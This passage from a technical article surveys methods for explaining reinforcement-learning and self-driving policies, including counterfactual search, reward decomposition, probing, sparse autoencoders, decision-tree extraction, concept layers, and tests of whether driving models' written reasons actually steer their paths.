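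The measure can mislead in two ways. First, a scene can have a high importance even when the choice between two of its actions hardly matters. On the motorway, moving left had an estimated value of 3.4, almost as high as slowing down. Second, and more seriously, the values are the network's own estimates. If the policy has never encountered a hazard, it may assign similar values to every action just before an accident, which would put that moment near the bottom of the ranking.

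StateMask, a method that Cheng and colleagues describe, directly measures how an agent's actions affect the return. It trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this barely lowers the return. The remaining steps are the critical ones. This is causal evidence, but it requires many runs with random actions, which for a car are acceptable only in a simulator.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

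A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to change for the policy to act differently. Saulières writes that such explanations are under-represented in reinforcement learning research. Atrey and colleagues cite work by Matthew Olson and others, who trained a network to generate images of game scenes in which an agent would choose another action.

If a few separate variables describe the situation, a program can search for the smallest change exactly. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, define the distance between two states as the number of steps by which their numerical variables differ, plus one for each category that differs. Their program then works as follows:

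1. It starts from the state to be explained and records the policy's action there.
2. It asks the policy what it would do in every state one step away.
3. If the action is the same, it adds that state to the "robustness region" and examines its neighbours too.
4. If the action is different, it records the state as part of the boundary and goes no further in that direction.
5. When no states are left to examine, the boundary states closest to the start are the minimal counterfactuals.

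Elashkin and Grumberg ran the program on a taxi game with 500 states, using policies from three stages of training by deep Q-learning:

| Situation | Training | Action chosen | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is next to its waiting passenger | None | Drive north into a wall | 9 |
| | Half | Pick up | 3 |
| | Full | Pick up | 3 |
| Passenger is waiting elsewhere | Half | Drive north, away from the passenger | 1 |
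| | Full | Drive south, towards the passenger | 125 |

The three states in the trained policies' pickup region differ only in the passenger's destination, which does not matter for a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changes the action, as it should. A large region is appropriate for driving south, because south is the right direction in many situations. The size of a region therefore does not by itself measure quality, and someone who understands the task has to judge whether the boundary is sensible.

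Such a search could expose a shortcut in the highway policy. Suppose the policy brakes in the motorway scene, and the smallest change that makes it hold its speed is a larger gap to the car ahead. A good driver would respond the same way. If the smallest change is instead removing a lorry from the next lane, the engineer has a reason to investigate. The program queries the policy itself rather than an approximation of the network, so it establishes which changes to the chosen variables alter the decision.

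The main obstacle is the number of states. The highway policy's table contains 20 values for positions and speeds. If each can move up or down in fixed steps, there are 40 scenes one step away, 800 two steps away and 10,680 three steps away. A shortened version of STACHE stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals, which helps if they are close. Some of the scenes it examines may be impossible in traffic, such as two cars in the same place. For a camera-based network, the variables would be pixels, and the smallest change that alters the policy's action might mean nothing to a person.

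### Splitting a value into its reasons

If developers build a reward from several parts, they can also estimate the future value of each part separately. This is reward decomposition, a method that Atrey and colleagues credit to Zoe Juozapaitis and others. The following invented example has one part for safety and one for progress:

| Action | Safety | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −1 | −3 | −4 |
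| Continue | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Advantage of braking | +5 | −3 | +2 |

Braking scores 2 higher than continuing because it gains 5 in safety and loses 3 in progress. An engineer can also see how close the decision was. If the progress reward had counted twice as much and the estimates had otherwise stayed the same, braking would have lost 6 in progress, and the car would have continued.

The separate values have to describe the same future behaviour. In Q-learning, each part $c$ therefore has its own update,

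$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*) - Q_c(s,a)\right)$$

where $r_c$ is that part of the reward and $a^*$ is the action with the highest total value in the next state. If each part used its own best action instead, the safety value might assume that the car will keep braking, while the progress value assumes that it will speed up.

For a policy that chooses the action with the highest total, the table gives the cause of the choice, because the policy decides by comparing the two sums. The table does not explain why continuing has a safety value of −6, which may depend on the gap ahead or on an irrelevant cue. The explanation is weaker if developers add the separate estimates to an existing policy that does not choose by value, because a policy and its value estimates can learn different shortcuts, as the agent's did in CoinRun.

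The method suits driving rewards such as PerlAD's, which already consist of separate terms. A network that learned only by imitation has no rewards to split, but inverse reinforcement learning can supply them if the inferred reward is a sum of named quantities.

### Reading and changing a plan

A policy's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input, may contain a plan for its next actions that the input does not show. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had learned from rewards, without a built-in planning program or model of the game.

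The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, each layer of the agent's memory held 32 numbers. One probe used them to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each probe had five possible answers, the four directions and "never", so it had only 5 × 32 = 160 weights and could hardly solve the puzzle by itself.

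The probes were much more accurate than similar probes given the board instead of the agent's activations. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was still improving a plan.

This is only a correlation, because a network can contain information that it does not use. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. To suppress the short route, they took the probe's weights for "never" and added them to the activations for squares along it. They also added the weights for a direction that led onto the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random numbers of similar size:

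| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe weights | Agent's own route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets of random numbers, so the comparison was necessary. The much higher success rates with the probe weights show that the plan helps cause the agent's moves.

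*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network of this kind constructs its plan. Certain groups of numbers in its memory, called path channels, store future moves. Fixed patterns of weights extend a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which allows an alternative to form. A programmer could recognise this procedure, although the network learned it in training.

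These results show that an opaque policy can sometimes be at least partly understood, but Sokoban is an unusually favourable case. The whole board is visible, every move has a predictable result, and the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. They also had to guess what the agent might represent before they could train a probe for it. In a driving network, a probe for "pedestrian about to cross" might fail because the network lacks this information or because it stores it in a form the probe cannot read.

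### Testing an interpretation by editing the network

Researchers can also test their understanding of a network by changing its weights. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues analysed how an agent recognises objects in CoinRun. They then edited its weights to make it blind to particular hazards and checked which hazards caused the edited agents to fail. If they have correctly identified how the agent detects an enemy, the edited agent should run into that enemy more often but avoid other hazards as before. Such a result would be causal evidence for their explanation and would be unlikely to occur by chance.

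CoinRun generates new levels automatically, and the researchers suspected that this variety made their agent easier to interpret. They proposed that networks in general become more interpretable as their training environments become more diverse. To support this, they compared how interpretable agents were with how well they handled new levels. If the researchers are right, varied training would make policies both easier to inspect and less dependent on shortcuts. Evidence from one simple game cannot show whether this also holds for city traffic.

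Gross and Spieker examined how all the units in a network work together, rather than looking for a particular object or plan. They built a co-activation graph, in which each point is a unit and each link shows how strongly two units' activations correlate over a chosen set of states. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, then gives a high score to units with strong links to other high-scoring units. They also grouped closely linked units together.

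Researchers compared the states in which the taxi policy completes one job with those in which it completes two. About 97% of the units fell into the same groups in both cases, so the network did not use separate regions for the two tasks. For two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When they cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of completing both jobs fell from 100% to 25%, about what the policy would achieve by choosing one of the four possible destinations at random.

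The graph shows only correlations. Cutting the connections tests causation, but the results can be hard to interpret. For a single job, the highest-ranked inputs included part of the passenger's destination, which is always the same on the first job and so can't help the policy tell one first job from another. Yet cutting the highest-ranked inputs together reduced the probability of success to zero. One possible reason is that the network had always received those numbers in training and could not work properly without them. It would be useful to cut some low-ranked inputs too and check whether the taxi still completes its jobs.

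### Applying these methods to driving networks

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that tries to separate features that share units through superposition. It converts a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list $z$, in which nearly every number is zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x,\,k)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

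TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. In the earlier example with two units and three features, a pedestrian at the kerb produced the activations −0.5 and 0.87. A successful autoencoder with $k = 1$ would turn these into 0, 1, 0, with one number each for the car, the pedestrian and the red light. In a real network, the numbers have no labels, so researchers have to infer what each one represents from the scenes in which it is high.

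In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a planner trained on 250,000 samples of recorded driving. The planner takes input from one front camera, along with the car's recent motion and a route instruction. Four successive blocks of the network combine this information in a list of 384 numbers, from which the planner proposes several paths and chooses one.

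In the last block, many of the autoencoder's features formed four groups that tended to be active together. The researchers could identify the route instruction from the most active group in 98.3% of scenes overall and 86.4% of right turns. Two of the groups also separated slow from fast driving on a straight route. Because the route instruction and the car's recent motion are inputs to the planner, these results show that the autoencoder can recover known information, but not that it can reveal an unknown reason for a decision.

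Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 camera images with three route instructions and two histories of the car's motion to measure how much the features depended on the camera. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining variation, about two thirds, did not involve the image. The exact share depends on which instructions and histories the researchers chose, and a small part of the variation could still decide whether the car brakes. Even so, the result is a reason for engineers to check whether a planner like this one responds properly to traffic.

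The researchers also tested individual features. They used an image-editing model to change a traffic light or add a stop sign while keeping the other inputs fixed, and some features responded consistently. In a separate test, they raised or lowered single features, and the planned path's sideways position, curvature or braking changed steadily in response. If a feature passes both tests, an engineer can trace a causal path from the traffic light, through the feature, to the braking.

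These experiments tested the planner on recorded moments without letting it drive, so an altered plan that seemed reasonable at one moment might still lead to trouble a few seconds later. In a more practical test, a small added network used the features to correct the planner's choice among its proposed paths, which reduced the selection error by 3.44%.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the causes of driving errors. The networks they studied score each proposed path for qualities such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. For each feature $i$, the researchers first estimated its contribution to a score $f$:

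$$\text{contribution}_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\left(z_i - \bar{z}_i\right)$$

A feature's estimated contribution is how fast the score changes as the feature increases, multiplied by how far the feature is from its average $\bar{z}_i$. With a slope of 0.4, a value of 3 and an average of 0.5, the estimate is 0.4 × (3 − 0.5) = 1. It is quick to compute, but it assumes that the score changes along a straight line. The researchers therefore checked the strongest candidates by setting each one to its average and rerunning the rest of the calculation.

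Motzkus and Bernhard then suppressed features associated with errors. They report that this made the planner better at avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and staying within the drivable area, without retraining. This is stronger evidence of what a feature does than a plausible name for it, because the intervention changed the outcome. But a feature that causes errors in common scenes may be useful in rare ones, and a better average score would not reveal the harm from suppressing it.

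Researchers are applying similar methods to vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements, usually a robot's. Gagvani and colleagues cite work by Swann and others in which changing individual features steered a robot's path. Other examples from 2026 include *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*.

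The two driving studies examined only a small part of each network. Motzkus and Bernhard examined the layer just before the paths receive their scores. Gagvani and colleagues studied the list of 384 numbers but not the large image encoder that supplies its visual information. If their planner missed a red light in low sunlight, their method might show that the relevant feature had stayed inactive. To find out why, an engineer would have to examine the image encoder as well.

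## Can a policy be built so that its reasons are visible?

Examining a finished network takes a lot of work and usually explains only part of it. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models that people can read. She pointed out that an explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because one that did would amount to a copy of the model and make the original unnecessary. Rudin regards the usual objection that readable models perform worse as a myth, at least where the inputs already have a clear meaning.

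Developers have tried to make policies readable by replacing the neural network with rules, by making it base its decisions on named concepts, or by training it to generate explanations of its decisions in words.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Each answer leads to another question or to an action, and the questions and actions are called nodes. The three-second braking rule is a tree with three nodes: one question and two actions.

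It is hard to train a tree by reinforcement learning directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. After 200,000 attempts it scored only 104.3 out of 200. They therefore trained a neural network first and had a tree copy it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

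1. The trained network plays the game several times, and the program records each state together with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training set from these records, and picks a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
3. A standard algorithm builds a tree that predicts the network's actions in this training set.
4. The tree plays the game, and the program records what the network would have done in each state that the tree reaches.
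5. The program adds these records to the earlier ones and repeats steps 2 to 4. At the end it keeps the best tree.

The fourth step addresses the trouble imitation-trained cars have when they drift out of their lane. The tree makes its own mistakes and learns from the network's actions how to recover. If the network always takes the action with the highest value, the weight of a state in the second step is its state importance, the same measure used to find critical moments in recorded drives. The motorway scene had an importance of 2.5 and the empty road 0.2, so VIPER would pick the motorway scene 12.5 times as often, and the tree can use most of its questions on important states.

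Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four tasks. Toy Pong is a simplified game in which a paddle has to keep a ball in play, and half-cheetah is a simulated running robot. The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
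| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Anyone can read the cart-pole tree at a glance, but the Atari Pong tree has 384 questions and 385 endpoints. No tree in that comparison was more than 16 levels deep, so an engineer can trace any single decision through the Pong tree, but she could hardly keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that a computer can always list the rules that led to an action in a VIPER tree, but that people cannot work through a deep one themselves.

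Much of this size is needed only for the last bit of performance. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21 in Atari Pong, and the final point required six times as many nodes. Some of the size is also avoidable. An older method that ignores how serious each mistake is needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, and according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), even VIPER's trees are larger than they need to be for their performance.

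A tree that copies a network can also have faults that the network lacks. When Bastani and colleagues checked the toy Pong tree by formal proof, they found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it, although the original network did not fail in that case. They found the part of the tree that chose the wrong action and added one question at the top to override it, which is a more direct repair than engineers could make to a network. A second check found no further failures. Because the tree and the network can have different faults, the tree should replace the network rather than be used to explain it.

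Trees need inputs that have a meaning. The Atari Pong network played from images, while its tree received a list of positions and speeds. A tree could replace the highway policy, whose input is already a table of vehicles. To replace a network that steers from camera images, it would need another system to turn the images into such a table first, and in a real car that system would be another neural network.

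### A gearbox in thirty entries

Carmakers already use readable policies in the form of look-up tables, which engineers adjust by hand. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team that included engineers from Bosch used reinforcement learning to produce such a table for an automatic gearbox. The policy chooses a gear based on the car's speed, engine speed and accelerator position. The reward penalises fuel consumption and any departure from a prescribed speed.

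The researchers first tried to learn a table directly. This needed more data than training a network, because each entry has to be learned separately, and it required choosing the boundaries between entries in advance. So they trained neural networks in a simulator and recorded each network's choice at 100 values of each input, a million combinations in all. They then trained decision trees of different depths to reproduce these choices, and turned the trees into tables.

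The boundaries of a table come from the questions in its tree. If input $i$ has $N_i$ different thresholds, the number of entries is

$$S = \prod_i (N_i + 1)$$

A tree with three levels of questions has up to seven of them. In the researchers' main example, two concerned the car's speed, four the engine speed and one the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. This is the half of the table for a lightly pressed pedal, with three identical rows merged:

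| Engine speed (revolutions per minute) | Up to 20.45 km/h | 20.45 to 39.54 km/h | Above 39.54 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 | Gear 2 | Gear 6 | Gear 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,667 | Gear 3 | Gear 3 | Gear 8 |
| Above 3,667 | Gear 3 | Gear 3 | Gear 5 |

The entry in the bottom right corner looks wrong, because every other row has gear 8 when the pedal is lightly pressed and the car is above 39.54 km/h. In a simulated test drive, the table shifted down to gear 5 at one point while the neural network stayed in gear 8, so the odd entry came from simplifying the network. Laflamme and colleagues noticed it by reading the table. An engineer could change the entry to 8 and test whether the policy improves.

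On the same drive, the table achieved 40.88 miles per gallon, compared with 38.76 for the existing hand-designed logic and 46.50 for the network, so it kept only about a quarter of the network's improvement. It followed the prescribed speed more closely, with no faults, while the other two had 8 each. The researchers chose this example because it was the smallest tree that beat the existing logic. Other trees of the same depth varied widely.

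Deeper trees came closer to matching the networks, and trees with six levels handled driving patterns absent from training about as well as the networks did. But a six-level tree can contain 63 questions. If these are spread evenly over the three inputs, the table has 22³ = 10,648 entries, too many to check by eye.

Even the small table does not show everything about how the car will behave. Because the reward did not include comfort, the policy changed gear much more often than the existing logic, which passengers might dislike. An engineer would be unlikely to guess this from the table's thirty entries, but it was obvious in the simulated drive.

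The method also depends on having very few inputs. The highway policy takes 20 positions and speeds as inputs, and trying every combination of 100 values for each would take 10⁴⁰ queries. VIPER avoids this by collecting only the states that the policies reach, so it provides less information about other states.

### Routing decisions through named concepts

Another approach keeps most of the network and makes only its last step readable. Researchers from MIT and Motional took this approach in the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in September 2026. Seven of the nine authors were at Motional, including the company's chief executive. The formulas appear in an earlier version of the paper, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

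CW-Net modifies a planner that learned from 80 hours of human driving by inverse reinforcement learning. The planner receives a description $s$ of the road, the route and other road users from the car's perception system. One part of the network, the generator, proposes several paths $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$, and another summarises the scene as a list of numbers $h$. An encoder $E$ combines $h$ with each path to produce a further list, $z_i$. The final layer $R$ turns this into a reward that estimates how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest reward:

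$$r_i = R(z_i), \qquad z_i = E(h, \tau_i)$$

The lists $z_i$ have no readable meaning. CW-Net therefore replaces the final layer with two new ones:

$$r'_i = R'(c_i), \qquad c_i = C(z_i)$$

The concept classifier $C$ turns $z_i$ into scores for named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new reward layer $R'$ receives only these scores. The researchers trained the classifier on scenes with labelled situations while training the reward layer to prefer the paths the original planner had chosen. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

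Suppose the planner must choose between braking and continuing, and the reward is twice the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" minus the score for "close to another vehicle". (The numbers here are invented.) The braking path scores 0.9 and 0.3, for a reward of 1.5. The continuing path scores 0.2 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.3, so the car brakes. If an engineer sets the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for both paths, the rewards become −0.3 and −0.1 and the car continues, which shows that this concept caused the braking.

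In simulation, the planner drove almost equally well with and without CW-Net, with all scores differing by less than 1%. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in a public planning challenge, though somewhat weak at setting off from a standstill. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a co-author of the CW-Net study who works at Motional, describes the original planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps" that CW-Net could help explain.

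### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net in a Motional test car, with a safety driver at the wheel and the concept scores on a screen. In the tests they describe, on a closed course and a private lot, the driver's first explanation for the car's behaviour was wrong three times.

The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When he moved the car further from them, the score fell and the car set off again. But this test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concepts run alongside the original reward layer and do not affect the decision. The evidence that the parked cars mattered therefore comes from moving the car, since this design does not guarantee that a high-scoring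 concept explains the decision.

At another location, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before the car braked, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with nearly the same pattern of scores and speeds, so the cone was not the cause. The planner had responded as if there were a stopped vehicle ahead.

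The car stopped for a cyclist every time and seemed to behave perfectly. But the score for "close to cyclist" on the screen stayed below 1%, and the driver became more cautious and began to engage the self-driving system at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner's input had no suitable way to represent one. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. Without the screen, the driver might have kept trusting a planner that did not account for cyclists.

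The researchers also showed these events to 120 people online. Half saw CW-Net's explanation and half saw a generic one, and all rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken view. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. For the *Nature* version, the team ran larger online studies with driving scenes from Las Vegas. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. In the three original cases, however, the explanation always pointed people toward the correct view, so those cases cannot show how people respond when a concept is wrong.

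### How faithful are the concepts?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because, in the main version, the reward layer's only inputs are the concept scores. This guarantee is stronger than a saliency map's, but it covers less than the phrase suggests.

It applies only to the choice among the proposed paths. If every proposed path involves braking, the car will brake whatever the concepts are. The cyclist test shows a similar gap, because a system outside the planner stopped the car.

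CW-Net also does not explain why a concept has a high score. In the cone test, the researchers learned that the planner was treating an empty road as if it held a stopped vehicle, but not what in the scene had caused the error. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The follower policy could include such a layer and still behave the same way. At a red light, its explanation might be "waiting at junction", with no sign that it was responding to the car ahead.

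The names can also be wrong. In the 2024 version, the classifier found 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but when it reported a concept, it was right only 23% of the time. If 100 scenes out of 1,000 contained a stopped vehicle, a classifier with these rates would flag about 335 scenes, about 258 of them wrongly. For the *Nature* version, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples, which made it accurate in a wide range of settings, according to MIT News.

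The scores may carry information unrelated to their names. The reward layer can respond to the difference between a score of 0.62 and one of 0.64. Because the classifier and the reward layer were trained together, the classifier could have learned to adjust a cyclist score slightly when the road curves, if this helped to reproduce the original planner's choices. The 2024 results give some reason to suspect this, because driving performance hardly changed even though the concepts were often wrong. One could test this by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and checking whether the car still drives as well. If it drove worse, its decisions would depend on details that the names leave out.

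A fixed list of concepts can also miss edge cases. If the list lacks "standing water" or "school bus with its stop arm out", the planner has to handle such a scene using the concepts it does have, and the screen will show one of those.

### Reasons in words

A model that explains itself in sentences could describe almost any situation, because it doesn't have to choose from a fixed list. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an Nvidia driving model that receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. The model writes a short reason, such as that it should move left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side, and then plans a path for about the next six seconds.

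The researchers trained it on examples of good reasons. For each example, they chose a moment half a second before a driver began to brake, turn or otherwise react. Annotators first marked possible causes in the two seconds of video before that moment, so that they could not cite something the driver had not yet seen. They then watched what the driver did next and wrote a reason connecting the causes to the action. People wrote or checked about a tenth of the examples, and AI models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest.

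These reasons are an observer's, since nobody asked the drivers why they had braked. The model therefore learns to write what a sensible person would say after watching the video, which tends to make its explanations plausible but does not make them faithful.

The first stage of this training increases the probability that the model assigns to both the reason and the driver's actions $a$, given the observations $o$. This probability has two parts:

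$$\log \pi(\text{reason}, a \mid o) = \log \pi(\text{reason} \mid o) + \log \pi(a \mid o, \text{reason})$$

A model trained to write reasons and plan paths can improve at each task separately. When it plans a path, it has access to the reason, the images and the car's motion. If the images and motion already determine the path, the model can do well at both tasks without using the reason.

Nvidia then added reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is for the quality of the reason, as judged by another AI model, the second is for the quality of the path, and the third is for agreement between the reason and the path. A model that writes "slow down" and then accelerates loses reward. This stage improved the measured quality of the reasons by 45% and their agreement with the path by 37%. On difficult scenes, the full model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced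 only paths, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often.

However, a model's written explanation can agree with its chosen path without having influenced the choice. Suppose the model slows down because of a parked van but writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian. The explanation matches the path, but the stated reason is false. The model could also choose a path from the images alone and write an explanation to match.

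### Do the stated reasons steer the car?

Several studies from 2026 tested this by changing the words. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took the reasons that four driving models had written, edited them, and had each model plan a path from the edited version while the images stayed the same. Some edits reversed the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to continuing on a clear road. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so the researchers also had the model plan from a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

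$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two paths. If reversing the decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moved it by 0.6, only 0.3 metres would be due to the change in meaning. Across different benchmarks and model designs, changing the meaning of the reason had a small effect compared with blanking out the camera images.

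A small effect could be a good sign, because the car should ignore text that wrongly calls the road clear when the cameras show a pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues therefore also changed the scene, using an image editor to erase the object that the model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections. The model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path. This is the same kind of test as removing the car ahead from the highway policy's input, but with photographs. From all the experiments, they concluded that the models' reasoning and driving were only weakly connected.

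The four models included a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained only on examples and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. The connection was weak in both. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory text instructions to brake hard, turn, or accelerate aggressively in the same scene. The models produced nearly identical paths as long as they had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5 even when the researchers removed both. Another model, OpenREAD, began to respond to the text once it had no images.

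The simplest way to test whether a driving model follows its written reasoning is to remove that reasoning. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that doing so slightly improved planning in Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA, and slightly worsened it in OneVL. When the researchers made the Alpamayo models write more randomly, the text sometimes became nonsensical, but the planned paths remained largely sensible.

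These findings are consistent with Nvidia's claim that reasoning improved its model. Training a network to write reasons may help it detect the relevant things in an image, even if it later plans without using that text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that a faster model can keep the performance gained from such training while losing the connection between its stated reasons and its actions. But a passenger reading the text would not know how little it had affected the decision.

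Researchers are trying to strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasons and its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a set of training examples labelled for faithfulness. Another AI model, Gemini, judged whether the reasons and actions were consistent, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of human annotators. However, a judge that sees only the text and the path cannot tell whether one caused the other. Stated reasons may be more useful as an alarm. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes comparing them with the planned path while the car is driving. If the stated plan is to stop for a pedestrian but the planned path continues, the mismatch reveals an error, even if it is unclear which of the two is mistaken.

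### Does readability cost performance?

The two tree studies and CW-Net allow a rough comparison between policies and their more readable versions:

| Task | More readable version | Performance compared with the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Tree with 769 nodes | Equal |
| Half-cheetah | Tree with 9,757 nodes | 4% lower |
| Gear choice | Table with 30 entries | 12% less fuel-efficient, with fewer speed faults |
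| Path planning | Concept layer on an unchanged network | Within 1% |

The Pong result gives some support to Rudin's position, because a policy made entirely of rules lost no performance. The inputs were a few meaningful numbers, which is where she expects readable models to do well. Gear choice has even fewer inputs, but the researchers wanted a table that a person could check, and that requirement eliminated most of the fuel savings. The half-cheetah tree hardly supports either side, since it did worse than its network and, with thousands of nodes, was still far too large to read. How much performance a readable policy loses therefore depends on how short its rules have to be.

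CW-Net's 1% result is weaker evidence than it appears that a planner can be made readable without losing performance. CW-Net preserved the planner's performance by leaving most of it unchanged, including the encoder that supplies the concept classifier's input. Making the planner fully readable would still require replacing the encoder, and nobody has shown how that would affect its performance.

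In both tree studies, the researchers also needed a neural network to find the readable policy. Training a tree or table directly worked worse, even though good trees and tables existed. Rudin could reply that this is a problem with training methods, and that the finished car would contain only the rules. That is a good answer for a gearbox, but a driving system would first have to turn camera images into a short list of meaningful facts, and all the methods that do this well are neural networks.

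Hand-written rules can also outperform a learned policy when programmers know which situations the car will face, as the rule-based program outperformed SimLingo on the changed Fail2Drive routes. On a real road, however, its programmers would have had to anticipate those changes.

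## Can safety be shown without understanding the policy?

Developers may not need a readable policy if they can show another way that the car is safe. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium stabilises mood. London concluded that for medical software, too, careful tests of accuracy matter more than explanations. A convincing explanation can even mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often preceded sudden death. A trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

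In "Against Interpretability" (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people usually want interpretability to achieve another goal, such as preventing errors or discrimination, and can often pursue that goal directly. For a driverless car, this would mean measuring how often it hurts people.

The comparison with drugs holds only if the patients in a trial resemble the patients who later take the drug, and the drug stays the same. Driving policies can fail either condition, because cars encounter edge cases missing from their tests and companies keep changing the software.

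### Counting miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. If deaths occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they have to drive without a death until this probability falls to 5%:

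$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would mean observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

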